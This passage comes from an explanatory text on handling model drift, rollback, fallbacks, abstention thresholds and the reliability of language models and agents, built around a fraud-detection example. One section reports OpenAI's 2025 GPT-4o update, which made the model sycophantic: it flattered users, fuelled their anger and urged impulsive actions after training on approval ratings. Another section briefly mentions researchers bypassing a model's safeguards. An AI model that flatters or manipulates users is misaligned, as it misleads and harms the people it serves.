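The separate waiting periods did help in one case, a stream with a brief fault followed 500 steps later by a real drift. RAR could retrain before the drift in all 30 runs, whereas a fixed wait of 5,000 steps still blocked retraining. Accuracy was 67.0% with RAR's rules and 62.5% with the fixed wait. The researchers built this stream after their planned test had shown no difference, so the result shows only that the benefit is possible.

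### What the score leaves out

The utility score counts every wrong prediction equally, but a team may reasonably accept many small errors to avoid one release that blocks thousands of loyal customers. The tests don't show that RAR prevents such a release, since the largest falls in accuracy depended much more on the stream than on the policy.

RAR avoided unnecessary updates. On the five streams with a known disturbance, before the disturbance it retrained between an eighth and a third as often as the alarm-triggered policy. Some of those early retrainings may have been justified, because the original data also drifted. Fewer updates also make a model easier to work with. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) warns that even a minor update can greatly change a system's behaviour, so a doctor may get a different diagnosis from the one the previous version would have given.

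In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), constant retraining gave the highest average AUROC over nine years (0.661), but its performance fluctuated noticeably. A policy that acted only in response to drift reached 0.641 at about a quarter of the cost.

Safeguards can look much better under a different score. In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) tested a controller that buys labels for a small random sample of recent cases and uses them to calculate an upper limit for the current error rate. If the limit exceeds 20%, the controller stops relying on the model for selected cases and schedules a rollback or retraining. The table shows results on medical images from a series of hospitals. The series returns to an earlier hospital to catch controllers that overreact. A retraining costs 12 units and a rollback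 costs 1.5.

| Policy | Total cost | Safety violations | Recovery time in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Regular retraining | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Controller without the safety check | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Controller with the safety check | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

The check added about a third to the controller's cost, but it eliminated the violations and shortened recovery. Part of this result follows from the design, because the controller hands cases over whenever it cannot confirm that the error rate is acceptable. The check also has an advantage over a canary because it uses a few purchased labels, while the canary has to wait for ordinary ones.

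### When rollback cannot help

A rollback replaces a bad release with an earlier version, as when a company withdraws a faulty version of a public chatbot, but it does not correct for drift. If the shop's new classifier turns out to be useless, a rollback restores Model A at 74%, which is still below the floor. Sadeghian and colleagues warn that an automatic rollback in credit or healthcare can silently bring back the deficiencies that led to the retraining. An older version is a remedy for drift only if it suits the present data, for instance because last December's pattern has returned.

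Rolling back the wrong component doesn't help much either. During its outage, Cloudflare moved two services to an earlier version of its traffic software. This reduced the damage, but the earlier version also could not use the bad file properly, and the main problem continued until engineers replaced the file. Cloudflare has since changed its systems to keep the last known good configuration where possible.

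A rollback also changes only future decisions. If the faulty classifier approved 500 fraudulent orders before the shop withdrew it, the goods have left the warehouse, and genuine customers it blocked may have bought elsewhere. The shop can still contact those customers and recall undelivered parcels, but to find them it needs a record of which version made each decision.

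## What the system does while the model cannot be trusted

The shop needs ten days to repair Model A even if somebody notices the failure on the first day, because the labels for retraining arrive a week late. A fallback is what the system does instead of acting on the model's output, and it limits the harm during those days.

### From single cases to the whole model

Fallbacks range from mild to drastic. The model can abstain on individual cases and pass them to a reviewer. A simpler model, a fixed rule, or people can take over every decision. As a last resort, the operator can switch the model off and do without its output.

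The table shows the shop's estimated daily errors after the drift, assuming that reviewers are right 95% of the time and that Model A is right on 62% of the 1,000 purchases with its lowest confidence scores. The fixed rule, which might block large orders from new accounts, is right 80% of the time with or without the drift.

| Who decides | Errors a day | Review time |
|---|---|---|
| Model A alone | 2,600 | None |
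| Model A, with its 1,000 least certain cases going to reviewers | 2,270 | 83 hours |
| The fixed rule | 2,000 | None |
| Reviewers alone | 500 | 833 hours |

Only the last option would bring the shop back above its floor of 85%, and it would take more than 100 reviewers working eight-hour days. The fixed rule leaves the system in failure but reduces errors by 600 a day. If the daily check of 50 random purchases raises an alarm on the first day, the rule prevents 5,400 of the 18,000 extra errors.

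If the alarm is false, however, the rule makes 1,200 more errors a day than Model A. Switching therefore reduces expected errors only if the chance that the model has failed is above 1,200 / (1,200 + 600), or 67%. With a real failure every 70 days and a false alarm about every six months, roughly three alarms in four are genuine. The shop should switch at once, but the margin is narrow, and a second day of checks could reverse the decision.

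Switching the model off works best when the model only advises. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* lists a mechanism to suspend use among the requirements for responsible deployment, and a surgeon can carry on without a risk score. The shop, however, still has to decide what to do with every order. With a fraud rate of 4%, approving them all would let through 400 fraudulent orders a day, and holding them all would drive customers away.

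### Chow's rule

To abstain on single cases, the system needs a threshold. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) credits the optimal rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right, E the cost of an error and R the cost of a review. Answering costs (1 − p) · E on average, so the model should abstain when that exceeds R, which means when

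p < 1 − R/E

If a review costs $15 and an error costs $100, the threshold is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. It equals the shop's accuracy floor only by coincidence. This calculation assumes that reviewers never err. If they are wrong 5% of the time, each review also incurs an average of $5 in errors, which raises its cost to $20 and lowers the threshold to 0.80.

*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a more general rule, in which the model abstains when the expected loss reaches the cost of abstaining. This rule covers errors that cause different losses. Accepting a $900 order with a 3% chance of fraud has an expected loss of $27, so the order should go to review if that costs $27 or less, even though the model is 97% sure the order is genuine.

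The rule works only if the probabilities are right. The next table divides the shop's purchases into three groups by Model A's confidence. In this example, drift does the most damage among the confident answers, as it would if fraudsters switched to hijacked accounts with a good history.

| Confidence | Purchases a day | Right before the drift | Right after the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 6,000 | 98% | 76% |
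| 0.90 | 3,000 | 90% | 74% |
| 0.62 | 1,000 | 62% | 62% |

Before the drift, Chow's rule sends the last group to review. Reviews and errors cost $57,000 a day, compared with $80,000 if the model answers everything. After the drift, a purchase with a confidence of 0.90 still appears to have an expected cost of $10. But such answers are now right only 74% of the time, so the true expected cost is $26, and the purchase should have gone to review for $15. Purchases in the most confident group should have gone to review too. The shop now pays $237,000 a day, while reviewing everything would cost $150,000 if it had the staff.

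*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The shop could require more confidence to approve an order than to block one, but it would need recent labels to set the two thresholds. Two days of random checks would measure the accuracy of the model's answers to within about 9 percentage points, just enough to distinguish 75% accuracy from 85%.

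### Answering fewer cases

Selective prediction is the study of models that may abstain, and its two main measures are coverage and selective risk. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases the model answers and selective risk as its average loss on those cases, which here is its error rate. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and normally lowers the risk too. *Explicit Abstention Knobs* cites a 2017 result on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When the network answered only 60% of cases, its five best guesses missed the right label in 2% of those cases.

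For the shop, the three groups give these figures:

| Lowest confidence at which the model answers | Coverage | Selective risk before the drift | Selective risk after the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 60% | 2.0% | 24.0% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 4.7% | 24.7% |
| No minimum | 100% | 8.0% | 26.0% |

After the drift, abstaining on 40% of purchases lowers the error rate by only two percentage points. Coverage at each threshold is the same as before the drift, so a shop that tracked how often its model abstains would see nothing unusual.

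*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for abstaining. A case is ambiguous if the model cannot learn the right answer for cases of that kind, for example because fraudulent and genuine orders look alike. A case is novel if it differs too much from the training data. A filter that compares each input with the training data can catch novel cases before they reach the model, but it does not take the model's mistakes into account. An order from a hijacked account may be neither ambiguous nor novel to the model, so the model may not abstain.

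*Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* warns that a system which fails to recognise an unfamiliar image may answer confidently when deferring would be safer. The article describes a contest in recognising skin conditions, in which the best algorithm's balanced accuracy fell from 82.0% on familiar data to 58.8% on data closer to clinical practice. Conditions missing from the training data were especially difficult.

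Newer methods try to keep the selective risk below a fixed target as the data change. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) sets this goal for decision models that use large language models, where a batch of labelled cases may arrive after each change. If concept drift leaves the inputs unchanged, no such method can guarantee the target without labels.

### Choosing who decides

Chow's rule does not account for how good the reviewer is at each kind of case. Learning to defer also estimates this, and gives each case to whichever of the model or the person is more likely to decide it correctly. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that this fails when one analyst is better than everyone else, because that analyst then gets every case.

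Suppose two analysts have one easy case and one hard case to split between them. Anna is right on 99% of easy cases and 95% of hard ones, and Ben is right on 98% and 75%. Anna is better at both, but she should take the hard case and Ben the easy one, because they then make 1.93 correct decisions on average, compared with 1.74 if they swap.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) builds limits on analysts' workloads into a fraud detection system. One model estimates the chance of fraud, and another estimates the chance that each analyst will decide a given case correctly. An optimiser then assigns a whole batch of cases at once to minimise the expected cost of errors within those limits. The system can learn from one analyst's decision per training case, whereas earlier methods needed a decision from every analyst.

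In tests on fraud alerts from a million artificial applications for bank accounts, the system reduced the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 8.4%. The nine analysts were simulated, with errors that followed a formula, so the gain with real people could be quite different. Drift would also make the second model outdated, because analysts who were good at spotting old frauds may miss new ones.

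Some methods train the classifier and the deferral rule together, which lets the classifier specialise in the cases it will keep. Alves and colleagues argue against this because the classifier will then be weakest on the cases it usually defers, which it has to decide itself whenever analysts are unavailable. Drift that fills the analysts' queue would force the classifier to decide those cases.

### Three computer systems with fallbacks

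*When Machine Learning Isn't Sure* (Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues, 2026) tests fallbacks on three models that help run computer systems. In each case, the system discards any prediction whose estimated uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

The first model predicts how much memory bandwidth a server will need, so that Google's engineers can design new servers. Six ordinary models had average errors between 6.6% and 8.5% on four familiar types of server, but between 56% and 94% on a new type called Amber. A Bayesian neural network, which gives a range of predictions instead of a single one, had an error of 8.7% on the familiar servers and an uncertainty of 1.2 gigabytes per second. On Amber, its error rose to 47.7% and its uncertainty to 15.6 gigabytes per second.

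A version trained on only two types of server was also more uncertain about the unfamiliar type it predicted poorly. Its error was about 12% on two similar types, where its uncertainty was 1.9 and 3.4, and 56% on Amber, where its uncertainty was 15.0. When the uncertainty is high, the engineer can run a slow simulation or drop the design.

The second model, Sinan, divides processor time among the parts of an online service. Its training data covered up to 150 users. Violations of the service's performance targets were close to zero in that range, but reached 5% at 200 users and more than 22% at 450. Its fallback is a simple rule that increases processor time by 10% when processor use is above 60%, and by 30% when it is above 70%. The researchers used past errors on similar inputs to calculate a range of likely values around Sinan's prediction, and the rule takes over when that range is too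 wide. This cut violations by 2–11%. A more cautious rule, used all the time, had the fewest violations but allocated up to three times as much processor time.

The third model, Heimdall, predicts whether a request to a storage drive will be slow. If the request is unlike the training data, the system sends it to two drives and uses whichever response arrives first. This reduced the average delay by 12% and the 99.9th-percentile delay by 56%. The system flagged about 5% of requests as uncertain. It measured uncertainty by each request's distance from the centre of the training data, which takes 7 microseconds to calculate. A Bayesian network would have taken 238 microseconds, more than twice as long as a typical request takes to complete.

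The new server type and the heavier load both changed the inputs, which made the failures easier to recognise. The results therefore provide little evidence about concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. Gohil and colleagues also distinguish fallbacks that use few resources, which can run alongside the model so that an answer is always ready, from those that use many, which should start only when the system needs them. The shop could run its fixed rule on every purchase and save human review for uncertain cases.

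### A monitor and a controller that engineers can verify

The Simplex design, from control engineering, offers a stronger guarantee. A complex controller, which can be a neural network, normally runs the machine. A monitor checks the machine's state at short intervals and switches control to a simple backup controller before the machine reaches a state from which the backup could no longer keep it safe. Engineers prove only the monitor and the backup correct. Leaving the network unproven is sensible because, as Gohil and colleagues note, methods for verifying neural networks work only on small ones.

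For example, consider a warehouse vehicle with a top speed of 4 metres per second whose brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second. From top speed it stops within 4² / (2 × 2) = 4 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the vehicle can travel another 0.4 metres between checks. A monitor that brakes whenever an obstacle is within 4.4 metres will therefore prevent a collision with any stationary obstacle, whatever the network does. The argument holds only if all of the following are true:

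- The monitor measures the real state of the machine and does not depend on the network for it.
- It switches early enough, allowing for the time between checks and the time the switch takes.
- The backup can keep the machine safe from every state in which it might take over.
- The physical conditions assumed in the proof still apply.
- No fault can disable the monitor, the switch or the backup when they are needed.

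This argument holds even if the network's performance drifts, but it can fail if the physical conditions change. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, the vehicle needs 8 metres to stop and can hit an obstacle despite the proof.

The design is harder to apply to fraud, because nobody can tell that an approval was wrong until the chargeback arrives. The monitor therefore has to track something the shop can measure immediately, such as the total value of orders above $500 approved without review. If the shop capped that total at $50,000 a day, it could lose no more than $50,000 a day on those orders, however bad the classifier became.

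### The sepsis alert at Michigan

The Epic Sepsis Model is a widely used product that warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for the chance of developing sepsis within six hours, and the University of Michigan's hospital set it to alert staff at 6. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the hospital's clinical AI committee deactivated the model in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. They explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is an example of concept drift.

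*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) adds that the pause followed reports from nurses and came three to four weeks after the hospital's first COVID-19 admission. Across the 24 hospitals, daily alerts rose from 953 three weeks before the first case to 1,363 three weeks after it, while the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients with an alert therefore rose from 9% to 21%.

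Wong and colleagues did not measure the alerts' accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker, so many of the additional alerts may have been justified. The evidence is therefore stronger that there were too many alerts than that they were false.

The pause may have been right in either case. Karandeep Singh, who heads the University of Michigan's clinical AI committee and co-wrote both papers, said in the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that nurses had found the number of alerts untenable. He added that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many. Neither paper examines whether patients did better or worse without the alerts.

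### Backups that fail too

A backup's overall accuracy can be misleading, because the backup mostly receives difficult cases. Suppose the shop has a second classifier with an overall accuracy of 88%. If it learned from the same data as Model A, it will probably struggle with the same purchases. Of the 1,000 purchases that Model A declines to classify each day, Model A would get 62% right. If the backup gets 65% right, it prevents only 30 errors a day. The shop should test the backup on these declined cases. A backup that uses different information, such as a rule that checks whether the delivery address matches the card, is more likely to help.

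A backup may also be unavailable when the system needs it. Gudipaty, Hanafy and colleagues, in *Practical Considerations for Failure Resilient ML Systems at the Edge*, studied crashes, not drift, on small computers close to their users. A backup that was already in memory took over in 3 milliseconds on average, but detecting the crash took 1.5 seconds. They warn that the detector can be wrong, that a machine may lack the storage for a backup, and that the program that controls the switch can itself crash. A backup can also slow a healthy service. When one model moved to a machine that already ran another, its response time rose by 17% and the other model's by 10%.

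Regular practice exposes many of these problems. The shop can run the fixed rule in the background on every purchase and score it when the labels arrive. To test the switch itself, it has to use the rule on live purchases. Doing this for one hour a month would cause about 50 extra errors.

### People as a backup

Reviewers can fall behind if the shop sends them too many purchases. At five minutes a purchase, eleven reviewers can handle 1,056 in an eight-hour day, which is enough for the 1,000 a day they normally receive under Chow's rule. If the shop stops trusting its confidence scores after the drift and sends them 4,000 a day, the backlog will reach about 26,500 in nine days. The shop would do better to let the fixed rule decide most cases and reserve the reviewers for those where an error is likely or expensive.

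Reviewers who see the model's answer may also repeat its mistakes. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed five experiments with 1,074 participants. In one, people chose chess moves with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time for 20 rounds and 20% of the time for the next ten. They chose good moves 69.6% of the time in the ten rounds before the change, 20.8% in the first five rounds after it, and 32.8% in the last five. Their initial choices, made before seeing the advice, did not show the same drop, so the loss came mainly from following bad advice.

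Liu summarises such a response by dividing performance after the change by performance before it. This again uses the area under the performance curve, here for a person. The two ratios are 0.30 and 0.47, so people kept on average about 38% of their earlier performance.

Misleading advice also made experts less accurate. In an experiment with 223 people who averaged more than 15 years' experience in dermatology, accuracy on cases with misleading advice fell from 51.0% before the advice to 43.9% after it. In a similar experiment on art with non-experts, it fell from 51.2% to 34.0%.

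Telling reviewers to distrust the model is a poor remedy. In the art experiment, people who did better when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. A tutorial in another experiment helped participants judge their own performance but did not make them noticeably more accurate when the advice was misleading. Liu cites a more promising result, in which people were less susceptible to misleading advice if they had to ask for it. The shop could hide the model's score until the reviewer has made a first decision. Otherwise, the same wrong recommendation can mislead all the reviewers at once, a risk Liu warns of for teams that share a model.

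In these experiments, people relied too much on advice over a few dozen decisions. The experiments do not show people losing their skills over years, but such a loss is plausible for reviewers who see only the purchases that a model declines. The shop's investigators check 50 random purchases each day, which would give them regular practice on ordinary cases, provided they decide without the model's help.

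## Language models and agents

The shop trained its own fraud classifier and decides when to replace it, but a company that rents a model has less control. Suppose the shop also answers 10,000 customer questions a day with a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Another company runs the model, and the shop uses it over the internet and cannot see its training data or retrain it. The floor is again 85% correct answers.

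### What can change

*Temporal Generalization* found that large language models do worse on later data. This is partly because their training text ends at some date. For the shop, much of this decline comes from concept drift. For example, the correct answer to a customer who asks how long she has to return a pair of shoes changes when the shop changes its policy.

The requests users send to a language model also change over time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less of a year earlier. This is covariate shift, and tests written for the earlier mix of requests will be of little use for judging how the model handles the new one.

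The provider may also change the model. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, between May 2024 and April 2025. This is about one every 70 days, as often as drift occurs at the shop. A lasting rise in errors proved that the fraud classifier's data had changed, but with a language model it could also come from an update.

The shop can tell these causes apart with a fixed set of old questions whose answers are still correct. If the model gets worse on them, the provider has changed something. If its score holds steady while complaints rise, the facts or the requests have changed. The set has to be large: to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 85% to 82%, the shop would need about 2,400 questions in each of two independent runs. With 200 questions, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 3.7 points from chance alone.

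### Repair without retraining

Training a large language model again is far too expensive for a customer and rare even for a provider. Operators have four cheaper repairs:

| Repair | What changes | What it can fix | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The documents the model reads with each question | Outdated facts | The search finds the wrong document, or an old one |
| New instruction | The system prompt, a standing text placed before every conversation | Tone, length, simple rules | Other behaviour gets worse |
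| Fine-tune | The model's parameters, through extra training on selected examples | Format, vocabulary, habitual mistakes | The model forgets other things |
| Version change | The whole model | Many things at once | New faults, and old instructions may not suit the new model |

In retrieval, software searches a collection of current documents for passages related to the question, then gives the model both the question and the passages. The shop can then correct a fact in minutes by editing a document.

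The accuracy this restores depends on the search. Suppose the assistant was 92% accurate at launch, and the correct answers to 20% of questions have since changed. If it gets all of those wrong, its accuracy falls to 0.8 × 92%, or about 74%. If the search finds the right document for 90% of the changed questions, and the model uses it correctly 95% of the time, accuracy returns to about 91%. But if the shop leaves its old returns policy in the collection and the search finds the current one only half the time, accuracy reaches about 83%, still below the floor. Retrieval also doesn't help when a model has the right facts but flatters customers or writes broken code.

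### OpenAI withdraws an update

In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI said the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In this kind of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

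OpenAI's tests before release looked good, but none measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which resembles a canary release, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, which is unsurprising because people often like flattery. The A/B test partly measured the same approval that training had rewarded, so a larger trial with the same measure might only have made OpenAI more confident. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

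| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | The release begins |
| Friday 25 April | All users have the update |
| Sunday 27 April | Early use and feedback show that the behaviour is unacceptable; late that night OpenAI changes the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | A full rollback begins and takes about 24 hours |

The episode lasted about five days. The new instruction reduced much of the harm within hours, and the rollback removed the cause. Both were possible because the update had caused the problem and the previous version still suited its users.

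OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let behavioural problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release, even when the measured results look good. It also planned an early trial for volunteers and fuller notes on each update. The authority to stop a release on a tester's judgement is probably the most useful of these changes, because the testers had noticed something that did not show up in the measured results.

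### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's Claude models began giving worse answers in August 2025, although the models had not changed. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes this to three faults in the systems that run the models. The company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), and a summary by the technology site InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), give the dates of the faults.

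| Fault | Main models affected | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for a different length of text | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September |
| A wrong setting on some servers corrupted the output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| A compiler bug disturbed the choice of the next word or word fragment | Haiku 3.5 | 26 August to 5 September |

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. That share rose at the end of August, reaching 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, encountered the fault.

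Anthropic's tests did not expose the faults in time. According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, the company admitted that they went unnoticed internally for too long. Claude runs on three kinds of chip, and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints didn't point to a single cause, but they still helped Anthropic find the faults. It opened an incident in the first week of September, about four weeks after the first fault began, and had fixes in place for all three faults by 12 September.

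Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, quality checks in more places and better tools for investigating complaints without sacrificing users' privacy. Mike Hearn, a critic quoted by InfoQ, found no sign of ordinary unit tests, which check a single piece of code against a known correct result. His criticism is fair at least for the compiler bug, because a test can check exactly whether a program has picked the most probable words, and it needs far fewer cases than a test of overall quality.

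The promised tests did not prevent a similar episode the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the tool:

- On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. Users preferred better answers, and the company reversed the change after 34 days.
- On 26 March it began to delete old reasoning from conversations that had been idle for an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. The repair took 15 days.
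- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in quality, and the company removed the instruction after four days.

The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were using different builds of the tool from its customers. Again, users' reports exposed the problems. One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 saved sessions with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first to editing it straight away. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in that analysis, but the symptoms match closely. The shop could keep similar records of its assistant, such as how often it consults a document before answering, and look for sudden changes without waiting for anybody to grade the answers.

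Afterwards Anthropic decided that more of its staff would use the public version. It also introduced a broad set of tests for every change to the system prompt, and gradual releases for any change that might reduce quality. When it reran its automated code review on the faulty change, with the full code available, the newer model Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

Both companies describe their own failures, and outsiders can check only part of what they report. But in both accounts, tests before release missed the problem and customers' reactions helped reveal it. A customer who relies on the provider to announce a fault may therefore wait for weeks.

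### Losing a model that has not failed

On 12 June 2026 the shop could have lost its assistant even though the quality of its answers had not dropped. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released two models, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that an order barring all foreign nationals from using either model arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

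Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m., and the error message recommended an older model, Opus 4.8. Even a customer that heard about the order immediately had at most 4 hours and 38 minutes before losing service.

The government imposed the controls after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) objects that weaker models could find the same ones. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days. The model came back with a stricter filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests in routine programming and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so the service was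 worse for some programmers than before.

This failure is easy to detect, unlike a silent one, but the three-question test classifies it only if the shop counts unanswered questions as wrong. Without a backup, the shop would have left 190,000 questions unanswered in 19 days. If it had switched from a model with 92% accuracy to an older one with 88%, it would have stayed above its floor and made 7,600 extra errors. The real disruption was probably smaller for most customers, because they had only had three days to start depending on Fable 5.

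Anthropic's other models stayed available, so an older one would have been enough as a backup in this case. A backup from another provider also covers cases where the whole company fails, a faulty update reaches all its models, or an order applies to everything it sells. But this kind of backup leaves three problems.

First, the same government can restrict both providers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says the order has broad implications for AI developers and their customers. Anthropic found that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, could also do what had alarmed the government, so a second American provider could in principle have received a similar order. Suppose each provider is unavailable for 19 days a year. If the outages are independent, the shop loses both providers for about one day a year, but if half of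 each provider's outage days come from orders that affect both, it loses both for about ten. Running a model on its own computers would protect the shop from a remote switch-off, but the shop would have to maintain the model.

The second problem is that instructions written for one model do not reliably work on another. Anthropic reports that each of its models behaves slightly differently and that it adjusts its products before every release. Models from different companies are likely to differ at least as much, and a fine-tune works only on the model it was made for. The shop has to test its instructions on the backup in advance and check that its contract with the second provider allows it to send the same customer data.

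Finally, a backup model does not protect against drift that affects every provider. If the shop changed its returns policy last week, the new policy is not in either company's training data. Giving both models access to the same current documents solves this problem better than a backup does.

### Recovery within a task

An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps, usually with tools such as a search engine or a payment program. Working in steps gives the agent a chance to recover from an error before anyone outside the system notices a failure. For example, a shop's agent tries to refund an order and receives an error message. It checks the order number, finds two digits swapped, corrects them and completes the refund.

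*Defining AI Agents*, a compendium of metrics by Lassiter and Bent (2026), includes a recovery rate from earlier work, called multi-step task resilience:

recovery rate = tasks in which the agent recovered by itself / all multi-step tasks

The denominator causes trouble, because an agent that never makes a mistake has nothing to recover from and scores zero. Compare two agents on 100 tasks, assuming that every task without an error succeeds:

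| | Careful agent | Careless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an error | 10 | 60 |
| Tasks with a successful recovery | 9 | 40 |
| Recovery rate as defined | 9% | 40% |
| Share of tasks with errors that recovered | 90% | 67% |
| Tasks completed | 99 | 80 |

The careless agent has the higher recovery rate even though it recovers less reliably and completes fewer tasks. Dividing recoveries by the number of tasks that contained an error gives a more useful figure, and the shop should report both that figure and the number of tasks with errors.

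A recovery rate also ignores effort. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System*, a study from August 2026, measures that effort for agents that control simulated household robots. It tested ten methods on 400 tasks, such as finding an object and carrying it to another room. The recovery cost covers the steps from the moment the agent leaves its normal course until it is back on it:

C = (1/W) · Σ (time of step t / normal time) · gₜ

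W is the normal amount of work left when the trouble starts, and gₜ is how far the effort in step t exceeds the normal level. Effort includes planning, movement, repeated attempts, lost progress and added risk. If ten units of work remain and the agent needs five steps, each with g = 4 and taking twice the normal time, the excess effort relative to W is 5 × 2 × 4 / 10 = 4.

Among successful tasks, the average cost was 11.6 in undisturbed runs and 36.3 when the researchers disturbed the physical surroundings. A success rate would not show this difference, because all of these runs succeeded. Undisturbed runs still had a cost because agents also make mistakes without any disturbance.

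The study keeps two other qualities separate. Stability describes how strongly a small change, such as a reworded instruction, disturbs the agent's course, and a lower score is better. Graceful extensibility, the term from Woods, becomes a stress capacity between 0 and 1, the most severe disturbance at which performance is still acceptable. Five of the ten methods show how differently these qualities combine:

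| Method | Tasks completed successfully | Recovery cost | Instability | Stress capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.299 | 0.66 |
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.302 | 0.85 |
| InnerMono | 49.5% | 43.5 | 0.149 | 0.53 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.264 | 0.21 |
| ReAct | 38.5% | 6.5 | 0.239 | 0.50 |

Reflexion and CoPAL completed almost the same share of tasks, but Reflexion's recovery cost was nearly five times as high. ReAct had the lowest cost of all ten methods but also one of the lowest success rates. A low cost alone doesn't show that an agent recovers well, because an agent that gives up early also has a low recovery cost.

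Improving one quality often worsened another. Giving the agent hints after a failed step cut the recovery cost from 59.1 to 33.7 but lowered the completion score from 0.89 to 0.82. A record of finished subtasks, meant to make the agent more consistent, barely changed the main stability score (0.679 to 0.677) and lowered completion from 0.90 to 0.75. Forcing stalled agents to act or stop raised completion from 0.83 to 0.92 but nearly tripled the recovery cost.

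The researchers also swapped the underlying language model and saw similar profiles. They conclude that resilience depends on the system and not only on the size of its model. But the three models they used all had between 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of size. All the results come from a simulator, and another language model judged part of the agents' progress.

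### The step or the task

Whether an agent that corrects itself is robust or resilient depends on whether the shop measures steps or whole tasks. When the refund agent entered the wrong order number, that step failed, but the agent then detected and repaired the error, so it was resilient at the level of steps. It was robust at the level of the task, which never failed because the customer received the right refund in time.

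Lassiter and Bent list robustness and resilience separately, but one event can count toward both. They define fault robustness as an agent's success rate with faults, such as error messages from a tool, divided by its success rate without them. An agent that works around every error scores 1.0 for robustness, and the same workarounds raise its recovery rate.

Recovering from bad steps makes an agent's performance on the whole task more robust. Suppose a task has 20 steps, errors are independent, any uncorrected error ruins the task, and drift raises the error rate per step from 1% to 3%.

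| Share of errors the agent corrects | Tasks completed before the drift | Tasks completed after the drift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 54% |
| 80% | 96% | 89% |
| 80% before the drift, 50% after it | 96% | 74% |

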